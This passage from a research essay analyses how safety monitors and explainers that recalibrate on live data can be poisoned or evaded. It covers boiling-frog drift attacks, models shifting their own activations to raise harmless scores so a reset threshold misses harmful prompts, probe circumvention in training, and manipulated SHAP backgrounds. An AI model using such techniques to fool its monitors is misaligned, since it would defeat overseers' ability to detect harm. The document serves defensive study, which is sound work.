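With 5% of the traffic, the adversary can move the centre by at most about $0.05r$ on average, and with 20% by at most $0.25r$. Moving it by $10r$ would take 91% of the traffic. Waiting longer doesn't raise these limits. If the window holds 1,000 points and the adversary controls 10% of the traffic, the centre gets 95% of the way to its limit after about 3,300 inputs in total, which might take a few minutes on a busy service. A larger window slows this down but doesn't change the limit.

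For sceptics, this is a better argument than the failure of any particular attack, because it covers the best possible attack by an adversary who knows everything about the detector. Kloft and Laskov's tests also support it. From the distances they had measured, they calculated that the 20 web attacks would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They then simulated one attack with a calculated requirement of 15.2%, and it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

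The simple formula assumes that the detector always accepts honest inputs. In practice, some of them fall outside the boundary as the centre moves. The detector then rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the drift can speed up. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to stop updating and return to a safe earlier state if the false-positive rate exceeds a cap $\alpha$. The limit on the average movement is then

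$$D_{\max} = \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}\,r.$$

If the adversary controls 10% of traffic and the false-positive rate is capped at 0.5%, the limit is $0.117r$, compared with $0.111r$ in the simple formula. The cap therefore restores nearly all of the protection, if the deployer can measure the false-positive rate reliably. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate that rate.

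An adversary can lower detection much less in the version of the bell-curve monitor that tracks a mean than in a threshold re-set. With 1% of the traffic, an adversary could lower the mean-tracking monitor's detection from 75% to about 74%, and with 10%, to about 66%. Planting 1% of the prompts used for a threshold re-set lowers detection to 1%. The mean is safer here only because the monitor ignores any input beyond a fixed distance.

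But a monitor that adjusted only its mean would often fail to fix the problem that made recalibration necessary. Shire and Kim looked at 120 combinations of model update and probe layer in which the false-positive rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. A shift in the mean score alone explained the change, to within a factor of 1.5, in 32 of them, and the mean and spread together explained it in 103. To repair most probes, the deployer has to let the new data change more than the mean, which gives an adversary more to influence.

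Kloft and Laskov's guarantee doesn't cover the probe repairs that deployers are most likely to use. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that they keep the radius fixed because updating it would let an adversary poison it too. A probe's threshold plays the same role as the radius, and Shire and Kim recommend repairing a probe by re-setting its threshold.

The guarantee also assumes that honest traffic stays centred in one place, but deployers recalibrate on live data because they expect that traffic to shift. If it drifts in the direction the adversary wants, honest inputs no longer pull the centre all the way back, and the adversary needs a smaller share of the traffic.

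### The boiling frog

The best-known experiments on slow drift come from network security. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector for floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim's computers. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal traffic, and flags measurements that don't fit them. It retrains every week on the previous week's data, leaving out anything it flagged. If traffic on a route has been unusually variable, the retrained detector treats more of that variation as normal, so an adversary can prepare for a flood by sending extra traffic along the same route.

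Rubinstein and colleagues first tested what an adversary could do in one week, using data from Abilene, a research network connecting 12 sites in the United States. The detector normally missed 3.67% of floods. An adversary who could see only the traffic entering their own route then raised the average volume of that traffic by 10% for a week, after which the detector missed 28% of floods. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier abstract by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), reported that 4% extra traffic doubled the miss rate.

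They then spread the preparation over several weeks, which they called a "boiling frog" attack. When the average traffic on the route grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. With 15% growth, it missed more than 70%. Growth of 1% or 2% a week also raised the miss rate, but more slowly.

The gradual increase made the preparation hard to notice. When traffic grew by 5% a week or less, the detector flagged only about 5% of the added traffic, and the rest went into the next week's training data. With 15% weekly growth, the detector flagged much more at first, but after about a month the unflagged traffic had distorted it so much that the flagged share fell to the same level as in the slower attacks.

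A single-week attack needed about 18% extra traffic to make the detector miss half of all floods. If the 5% weekly increases compound, traffic in the third week would be about 16% above its original level, so the gradual attack would need only slightly less traffic at its peak. The adversary's main advantage would then be that traffic changes little from one week to the next.

These results are compatible with Kloft and Laskov's finding that patience doesn't help an adversary with a small share of the traffic, because their formula applies to an adversary whose share stays constant and a detector whose boundary has a fixed size. The boiling-frog adversary sends more every week, and the network detector re-estimates both the normal patterns and the alarm threshold each time it retrains. A safety monitor that regularly refits its threshold and normalisation on accepted traffic would have more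 in common with the network detector than with Kloft and Laskov's.

The multi-week figures call for caution because they come from simulated traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real data, but the traffic changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attack. They therefore simulated traffic that followed the same pattern every week. They consider this an easy case for the detector, since any lasting change must come from the adversary, so its failure there is a bad sign. However, the simulation can't show how quickly the attack would work on a real network, where ordinary changes might hide the added traffic or cancel its effect.

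The adversary in these experiments also needed only a tiny share of the whole network's traffic. Abilene's 12 sites give 144 possible routes, and the adversary added traffic to one. If all the routes were equally busy, 5% extra on one of them would be about 0.03% of the total. A safety monitor could be similarly vulnerable, depending on how it uses its data. A single threshold for all traffic gives an adversary little influence unless their prompts make up a meaningful share of the total. If the deployer calibrates a separate threshold for each language or subject, an adversary could concentrate on a rarely used one. On a service with a million prompts a day, an adversary could supply 2% of the traffic in a language with 5,000 daily prompts by sending about 100.

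## Whether a monitored model can shift its own activations

In the attacks described so far, someone outside the monitored model supplies the misleading data. The model could also influence a recalibration if it could shift its own activations. This would be a threat only if the model could do so without changing its text, because a text monitor or a human reader could notice a change there. Something, such as the model's training, would also have to favour the shift, and the shift would have to mislead a monitor that recalibrates.

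Researchers have mostly tested whether models are able to shift their own activations. Current models can easily strengthen a concept in their activations when prompted to, but they have shown very little control when they have only a score to learn from.

### Control learned from feedback

In neurofeedback, researchers reduce a person's brain activity to a single number and show it to them. With practice, people can learn to change that number. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, gave language models a similar task. They recorded a model's activations on sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 based on where its activations fell along a chosen direction. The model saw a series of these labelled sentences and then had to produce activations that matched one of the labels.

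In the "explicit" version of the task, the model wrote its own sentence. In the "implicit" version, the researchers replaced its reply with a random sentence from the dataset, so that only the activations could change. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models shifted their activations in the requested direction in both versions, but much less in the implicit one. Control was stronger in larger models, in deeper layers, and along directions with a clear meaning, such as the direction used by a morality probe. Ji-An and colleagues treat this probe as a stand-in for an oversight system.

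In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object that a model could do this without access to its own activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are about kindness, the model can write another sentence about kindness, and writing those words will produce the matching activations. An outsider who read the same examples could do as well. The objection also applies to the implicit version. The model may have been preparing a kind sentence before the researchers overwrote its reply, and traces of that plan could remain in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues say they don't claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

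Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples. Their models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score from 0 to 100 after each turn. The models were told to maximise the score but not what it measured. In some sessions the score rose with a probe's output, in others it fell as the output rose, and in others it was random. A model that can control its activations should raise the probe's output in the first case and lower it in the second. The output of a sentiment probe at the middle layer drifted upwards in all three.

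Aoki and colleagues ran 120 statistical tests across four models, three topics and five layers, half on the probe's output and half on the model's own judgement of the sentence. They found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 tests, more than chance would explain, but every effect was small (less than half a standard deviation for the probe's output). The results varied a lot between models, and Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control, but note that failing this test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability.

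### Ten models and six safety monitors

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments designed to separate the possible explanations. In the first, one model wrote sentences and saw a score computed from a second model's activations as the second model read them. If access to its own activations helps, a model should be better at moving its own score than another model's. The researchers used 42 scores, most of them chosen to be hard to guess from the text, and scaled so that 98% of ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range.

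After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so their success came at least partly from working out which sentences scored well, as Aoki and colleagues had suspected.

The second experiment fixed the sentence, so the model could change the score only by processing the same words differently. For each of ten models, Baldelli and colleagues compared sessions with instructions to raise the score and sessions with instructions to lower it, then subtracted the results of sessions that had the same instructions but showed random scores. By turn 30, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest remaining gap, at 1.8 points. The gap was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and only 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

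Baldelli and colleagues then replaced the 42 scores with those of six monitors trained to detect concepts such as deception and immoral actions. Eight models repeated sentences that the monitors already scored fairly high. No model learned to lower the scores. Only Qwen3.5-27B showed any control in the requested direction. Its gap was about one point out of 100, came from raising the score, and appeared only when the instructions did not explain what the score measured. Letting the models reason before each sentence made the results noisier and produced no lasting control.

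The monitors' scores on these fixed sentences also drifted by tens of points during a session, whether the feedback was real or random. The growing conversation around a sentence therefore affected the scores far more than any control the models had learned. For a deployer who recalibrates on live traffic, a change in the length of users' conversations is probably a bigger risk than a model that has learned from feedback in this way.

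### Control on instruction

In a different kind of experiment, the model is told directly what to represent. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had Claude models copy a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence matched a stored pattern for that word. In every model, the match was closer when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Telling Claude Opus 4.1 it would be rewarded for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction. In that model, the pattern faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the text.

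The models were worse at suppressing the word. When the prompt said not to think about it, most of the models still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. Lindsey also acknowledges that the activations may reflect preparation to write about the word, although the prompt said to write nothing except the sentence. Ji-An and colleagues' implicit task has the same weakness.

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026), Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues extended this test to 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 neutral sentences and ten concepts, such as bread, and measured each shift in standard deviations of the concept's strength across sentences when the prompt gave no instruction about it.

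| Instruction while copying a sentence | Result |
|---|---|
| Think about the concept | 20 of the 25 models strengthened it by more than five standard deviations |
| Do not think about it | Most models returned it to about its normal level; the largest drop below that was 1.45 |
| Think about it at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Most models followed the order |
| Think about it in one part of the sentence | Partial success, best at the end of the sentence |
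| Think about it at one layer only | No model succeeded |

These abilities don't simply increase with a model's size. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the best overall score, and within most families newer models did worse. But the overall scores of two Olmo models, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of the training was meant to teach activation control.

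Kowalski and colleagues also tested whether linear probes could detect the concept, with a 1% false-positive rate on sentences copied without an instruction. The probes detected it in nearly every trial where the model was told to think about it, except with the two newest model designs. When the model was told not to think about it, they detected it in only 5% to 21% of trials, which Kowalski and colleagues describe as evading the monitor. Three other kinds of monitor, including ones that describe activations in words, showed the same pattern.

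"Evading" seems too strong a word for this result, because the model was copying a sentence unrelated to bread and only had to avoid bringing bread up. A model hiding harmful activity would have to keep using a harmful concept while concealing it from the probe, which is probably much harder. Kowalski and colleagues also note that concepts such as deception may be harder to control than bread.

### Why the experiments give different answers

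The task is much simpler when the prompt names the concept. If the concept is bread, for example, the model already has a representation of it and can keep that representation active through an unrelated sentence. A model given only a numerical score has to determine what the score measures and then find an internal change that affects it.

This can't be the whole explanation, because in some sessions Baldelli and colleagues did name the concept and suggest an internal strategy, and the models did no better. A more important reason is that they measured control by subtracting the results of sessions with random scores, which used the same instructions. If an instruction to think about deception immediately raised a deception monitor's score by 20 points, it would do so in both kinds of session, and the subtraction would remove all 20 points. The experiment therefore measures only what a model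 gains from feedback, and can't show how much an instruction alone would change a monitor's score.

Baldelli and colleagues suggest that neurofeedback can help estimate an upper limit on the threat, because it gives the model unusually easy conditions. This seems reasonable for control learned within a conversation, but the limit doesn't apply to instructed control. A deployed model normally wouldn't see its monitor's scores, though it might know roughly what the monitor looks for. In that respect, the instructed experiments are closer to deployment.

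The effect sizes aren't directly comparable either. The strength of a model's representation of bread probably varies little between neutral sentences, so a modest absolute change can amount to many standard deviations. Baldelli and colleagues' scales instead cover nearly the whole range of scores for ordinary sentences.

### Why raising scores could be enough

In both kinds of experiment, models were better at raising a signal than at pushing it below its normal level. This is reassuring for a frozen monitor, because a model has to lower the scores of harmful inputs to get harmful activity past it. Raising the scores of harmless inputs only causes false alarms.

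If a monitor recalibrates on those harmless inputs, raising their scores could be just as effective. This is an inference from how recalibration works, not an experimental result. The table uses the bell-curve example, where the threshold is 2.33. It shows what happens if the model shifts some of the scores by 1 and the deployer then resets the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on harmless prompts.

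| Scores that the model shifts | Frozen monitor: harmless flagged | Frozen monitor: harmful caught | After re-setting: harmless flagged | After re-setting: harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 1% | 75% |
| Harmful lowered by 1 | 1% | 37% | 1% | 37% |
| Harmless raised by 1 | 9% | 75% | 1% | 37% |
| All raised by 1 | 9% | 95% | 1% | 75% |

If the model raises the scores of harmless prompts by $\delta$, the new threshold is $2.33+\delta$, and the monitor catches a share $\Phi(0.67-\delta)$ of harmful prompts, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. If $\delta = 2$, the monitor would catch only 9% of harmful prompts. The model might not need to raise every harmless prompt's score, because a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends only on the highest few of these scores.

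The deployer could easily make the problem worse by resetting the threshold. A rise in false alarms from 1% to 9% looks like ordinary drift, and a reset is the usual remedy. It would bring the false-positive rate back to 1%.

But the last row of the table shows that if the model raises the scores of harmful and harmless prompts equally, recalibration cancels the effect. To avoid this, the model would have to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, or raise its scores only while the deployer was collecting reference data. Telling the two kinds apart may not be difficult, since a probe works only if the activations already differ between them. Recognising when reference data is being collected is likely to be harder, especially on live traffic, where the reference prompts look like any others.

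Stored reference prompts limit the model further. A model whose weights haven't changed produces essentially the same activations whenever it gets the same prompt in the same context, so it can't gradually raise its scores on stored prompts between recalibrations. Those scores could shift only if the model were updated or something in the context changed, such as the date or the system prompt.

The experiments on activation control also differ from this scenario. They measured activations on a sentence in the model's own reply, while Shire and Kim's probes score the user's prompt. Nobody has shown that a model can control its activations in the same way while reading a prompt, or that it can raise the score of a probe for harmful requests as easily as it can represent the concept of bread.

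No published experiment appears to have tested a model against a monitor that recalibrates. Baldelli and colleagues and Kowalski and colleagues used frozen monitors, and Shire and Kim don't count the model itself among their attackers. The closest evidence is from the model mentioned earlier, which researchers fine-tuned to edit its own activations. According to Shire and Kim, it could still evade monitors that the researchers had refitted on its ordinary activations. This suggests that refitting a monitor doesn't always prevent evasion, but the researchers had deliberately trained that model to hide.

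### Whether training could favour such a shift

Raising the scores of harmless inputs would cause false alarms at first and help the model only after the next recalibration. A training process would therefore favour this behaviour only if it could respond to delayed benefits. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training does so. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by driving away users who are hard to predict, instead of by predicting its users better.

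Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. It is revealed if the learning algorithm would tend to find that behaviour, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it wouldn't. The incentive to drive users away may be present in a recommender but hidden if its learning algorithm optimises only for the next click.

The researchers built two simple tests of whether an algorithm keeps such an incentive hidden. In one, a system predicts two random numbers, and the best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round.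 Because the researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, it should learn not to cooperate.

In both tests, systems given ordinary training almost never found the delayed benefit. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the systems often sacrificed present performance to make their own future easier, even though performance was measured the same way. In another experiment, a standard method called Q-learning had the same problem without a population. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

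In a simulated news service, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster but also caused larger changes in users' interests and in who used the service. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the recommenders between copies of the simulated service, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. Rotation had mostly worked in two simple tests but did not work here.

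These systems were tiny compared with a language model, so they show only how an unwanted incentive could arise. A lab might train several versions of a model, recalibrate a monitor separately on each version's traffic, and keep the version whose harmful outputs are flagged least often. If one version happened to raise the monitor's scores on harmless prompts, its threshold would be higher and fewer of its harmful outputs would be flagged. The lab would then be selecting for the shift without knowing it. If the lab instead trained each version on individual replies with a frozen monitor, the model would have no recalibration to benefit from.

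A prompt could also give a model a motive to shift its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, a promised reward was enough to change Claude Opus 4.1's activations without any training for that purpose. However, the prompt stated exactly what would earn the reward. A model influencing its own recalibration would have to work out on its own that raising its scores on harmless inputs now could help it later.

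### When repeated recalibration settles in the wrong place

A monitor and a model that adjust to each other might eventually both stop changing. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In its example, a bank expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

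Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the deployed predictor, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from deploying it, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ its loss on an example $Z$. A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Retraining on the new data gives the same predictor again, so the process stops there.

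Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the predictor gives heads a probability of $\tfrac12+\theta X$. The true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the prediction affects the result. Each retraining sets the new $\theta$ to $\mu+\varepsilon\theta$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2 and $\theta$ starts at 0, repeated retraining moves $\theta$ to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable point $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)=0.25$.

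However, the predictor with the smallest average error has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)\approx 0.33$. It slightly exaggerates the odds, which makes the coin more predictable and so reduces the average error. The systems in Krueger and colleagues' tests learned to exploit the same kind of benefit.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data do not react too strongly to the predictor. The condition is $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ measures the curvature of the loss, $\beta$ measures its smoothness, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can change when the predictor's parameters $\theta$ change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these assumptions fails.

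Retraining can also converge to a bad predictor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable point has the largest possible average error, and retraining converges to it whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$.

A recalibrated monitor's threshold can also stabilize at a value that misses most harmful prompts. In the example above, where the model raises the scores of harmless prompts by 1, the threshold moves to 3.33 and stays there through every later recalibration. The false-positive rate is exactly 1%, but the monitor misses 63% of harmful prompts. A deployer who saw that the threshold had stopped moving might reasonably conclude that recalibration had corrected for the model's shift.

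The threshold could also move further than the model's initial shift. Suppose the deployer trains each new version of the model on conversations that the monitor didn't flag, then resets the threshold on the new version's harmless traffic. A higher threshold lets more high-scoring conversations into the training data, which might raise the next version's scores. If the initial shift raises harmless scores by $a$, and each one-unit rise in the threshold adds another $k$, the threshold settles at $2.33+a/(1-k)$, if $k$ is below 1. With $a$ and $k$ both equal to 0.5, the final rise is twice the initial one. This calculation is hypothetical, and Perdomo and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it, because the loss function behind a threshold reset is neither smooth nor curved enough.

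### Shifts that nobody intended

A model's activations can shift without the model deliberately concealing anything. Duan found that ordinary fine-tuning often moves the activations a probe relies on, even when the probe plays no part in training.

Training against a probe can have a stronger effect. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained models to stop behaviours such as sycophancy and cheating on tasks, using readings of the models' activations as part of the training signal. They found that the probe can stop detecting a concept because the concept moves to a different direction, disappears from the layer, or remains there in a more complex pattern that a linear probe can't read. They call this circumvention rather than obfuscation because "obfuscation" suggests an intention to conceal, while the training algorithm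 only changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss.

Whether a probe stays reliable during training depends heavily on how training uses its score. If the training algorithm can change the weights specifically to lower the score, it can alter the activations without changing the behaviour. If the score is used only to reward some outputs over others, this shortcut is less direct, and Fel and colleagues found that the original probe remained largely reliable. Even when the original probe failed, a new linear probe fitted to the trained model could recover the concept in most settings. This supports updating monitors, although fitting a new probe takes labelled examples.

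Models can also learn to circumvent monitoring in fairly realistic conditions. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. When the researchers added a deception detector to the training, some models learned to evade it.

Ordinary training, with no penalty from a detector, might also cause large shifts. *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post by bigsnarfdude (2026), interprets a figure from the same work as showing that deception probes tested outside the coding tasks fell from an AUROC of 0.991 to 0.376 after such training. If this is right, the probes ended up ranking deceptive examples below honest ones more often than not.

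Recalibration shifts the threshold in the same way whether scores on harmless inputs rise accidentally or deliberately, so a deployer has to guard against both. The difference would still matter for deciding whether to trust the model at all. A deployer could test for it by running the same stored prompts with and without signs in the context that a recalibration is under way. An accidental shift from fine-tuning should appear in both conditions, while a rise that appeared only with those signs would be much harder to explain as a side effect.

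## Explainers that are refitted on deployment data

Deployers often use an explainer to find out why a model's activations have shifted or why a monitor flagged a prompt. If the explainer also recalibrates itself on deployment data, anyone who can influence those data may be able to distort its explanations. A distorted explanation could lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct flag, or an auditor to approve a model that should have failed, even though it doesn't let a harmful prompt past the monitor.

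Researchers have manipulated explainers that compare an input with background data. There is only indirect evidence that probes that learn without labels can be manipulated, and almost none for tools that translate activations into text.

### Explanations relative to a background

Many explainers divide a model's output among its input features. One common way is the Shapley value, which a popular method called SHAP estimates. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in the set $S$ have the input's values and the other features have values drawn from the background data. A feature's Shapley value is the change in $v$ when that feature joins the set, averaged over every order in which the features could join. With two features there are two orders, so

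$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big].$$

For a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, both brackets equal $w_1(x_1-\mu_1)$, where $\mu_1$ is the background mean of the first feature. In general, $\phi_j=w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$.

The model $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ outputs 10 for an input with $x_1=3$ and $x_2=4$. The table shows how the explanation changes with the background.

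| Background means of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Average output | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2.5 and 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

$x_1$ is the main reason for the high output with the first background but seems irrelevant with the last, although the model and the input are the same. Each explanation is correct for its own background, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal any manipulation.

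The linear probe from earlier sections works the same way. Each term $w_jz_j(x)$ in its score is the Shapley value of one activation relative to the training prompts. If the deployer restandardises the probe on new traffic, both the score and its explanation change. Refreshing only the explainer's background data changes the explanations reviewers see, but not which prompts the probe flags.

This kind of explainer is harder to manipulate than a threshold, at least with ordinary-looking inputs. Suppose the background is recent traffic with means of 1 and 1, and an adversary supplies a share $\rho$ of that traffic, with $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$. The credit to $x_1$ falls to $4(1-\rho)$. The adversary would need to supply 25% of the traffic to make this equal the credit to $x_2$, whereas 1% of the reference data was enough to ruin a threshold when it was re-set. Extreme inputs would be more effective.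 For example, supplying 10% of the traffic with $x_1=16$ would reduce the credit to 1.

### Experiments on manipulated backgrounds

Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, manipulated a different kind of explanation, the partial dependence plot. It shows how a model's average prediction changes with one variable $c$. The explainer sets that variable to a value $z$ in all $N$ rows of a dataset and averages the predictions:

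$$PD_c(z)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(X_i \text{ with } c \text{ set to } z\big).$$

They altered only the other columns, not the model or the plotted variable. In a linear model, this can move the whole curve up or down but can't change its shape, because the other columns add the same amount at every $z$. But if the effect of age depends on blood pressure, altering the blood pressures changes the shape of the age curve.

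Their main example was a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, that predicted heart attacks from 13 variables. By altering patients' resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate, they could make the prediction appear to rise or fall with age. They also altered three variables to change the plot for sex. One version showed a dependence of about 0.5, an even result that hid the model's use of sex, and another showed about 0.7, which would make an auditor suspect bias.

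The altered data looked similar to the original, with an average Jensen–Shannon distance (0 for identical distributions) between 0.021 and 0.027. But if that average includes unchanged variables, the distance for the altered ones was several times larger. In the age example, where two of 13 variables were altered, those two would have an average distance of about 0.14 to 0.18.

The changes to the plots could be small too. In another test, Baniecki and colleagues moved the age curve as far from the original as they could. By their distance measure, it typically moved by about 0.02 on the probability scale for the support vector machine and a neural network, and by less than 0.005 for a random forest. A reviewer who checked only whether the curve rose or fell would be easier to fool than one who also checked by how much.

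They conclude that more complex models are more vulnerable. This held for gradient-boosted trees, but on the heart data, adding trees to a random forest made its plot harder to distort. The attacker could also alter the dataset freely, and the auditor had no copy of the original. These conditions fit a dishonest developer or an insider better than an outside user.

An attacker may not need to alter any data. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) manipulated Shapley explanations by choosing which data points went into the background sample. They tested this in a fairness audit, where the explainer estimates how much each feature contributes to a difference in outcomes between groups. The biased sample made a sensitive feature look less important, and the manipulation went undetected.

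The need to avoid detection limits the size of such an effect. In a background of 100 rows, a feature's mean varies by about 0.1 standard deviations by chance, so a shift of 0.2 standard deviations wouldn't look strange. If $x_1$ in the linear example has a standard deviation of 1, that shift lowers its credit from 4 to 3.6. With 1,000 rows, a similarly inconspicuous shift would lower it only to about 3.9. But small backgrounds are common. Baniecki and colleagues note that explanations often use 100 to 1,000 observations.

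### Probes that learn without labels

Some probes need no labels, so a deployer could refit them on live traffic without human work. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, often called contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a model treats as true, even when its answers are false.

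The method turns each yes-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The probe reads the model's activations on both and gives them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training minimises

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

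Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers.

But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can also satisfy this objective by tracking any yes-no property of the question instead of truth. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "yes" statement and 0 to the "no" statement when the question mentions a chemical, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, but it would carry no information about truth.

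The proof alone doesn't show that a real probe would learn such a property, because the property also has to be easy to read from the activations. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments and found settings in which unsupervised methods learned a prominent feature that wasn't knowledge. They also expect later methods to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. The two papers are compatible if truth happened to be the most prominent feature in the data Burns and colleagues used.

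*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that label-free training matches or exceeds human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. This is good evidence that a model's knowledge can be prominent enough to find, but the work doesn't involve an adversary trying to make something else more prominent.

An adversary who could influence the refitting data wouldn't need to supply any false labels. They would only need to make another feature stand out more than truth does. Suppose, as a simplification, that the probe follows whichever feature varies most. Truth takes values of 1 and −1 equally often, so its variance is 1. Another feature, such as the tone of the question, has a variance of 0.5 in ordinary traffic. If an adversary's questions have tones of 3 and −3 equally often, and make up a share $\rho$ of the traffic, tone overtakes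 truth when

$$0.5(1-\rho)+9\rho>1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho>5.9\%.$$

The adversary would achieve nothing with 5% of the traffic, but 6% would be enough to make the probe measure tone. Rubinstein and colleagues' network detector had a similar weakness, since extra variation on one route changed which patterns it classified as normal.

No published experiment appears to have tried this on a safety probe, but the results from Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it could happen without an adversary if users' habits changed enough to make a different feature prominent. A simpler problem with refitting is that when the two probabilities add up to one, swapping "true" and "false" everywhere leaves the loss unchanged. The deployer therefore needs outside information after each refit to know which end of the scale means true.

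### Tools that turn activations into text

Newer explainers describe activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to do this at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One copy, the verbaliser $V$, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average error

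$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2,$$

which requires no labels. The finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The foreign language appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, so the researchers looked for faulty training examples. They found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

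The descriptions often contain false details. For example, one named a particular historical source when the text was about Korean historical records in general. Broad themes and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more reliable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for those. But reviewers who are used to ignoring odd details might also ignore a sign that someone has tampered with the tool.

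The training objective would work unchanged on live traffic. An adversary with a small share of the data might have little influence, because the researchers rescale every activation vector to the same length, so one extreme input can't dominate the average. However, the objective doesn't require the words to have their usual meanings. The two copies could in principle learn to describe a rare kind of activation in misleading terms and still reconstruct it well.

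Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, and the reconstructions were almost as accurate as those from the original descriptions. This is reassuring about ordinary training but less so about poisoning, because the training data weren't malicious and paraphrasing might not remove a consistent swap of one topic for another.

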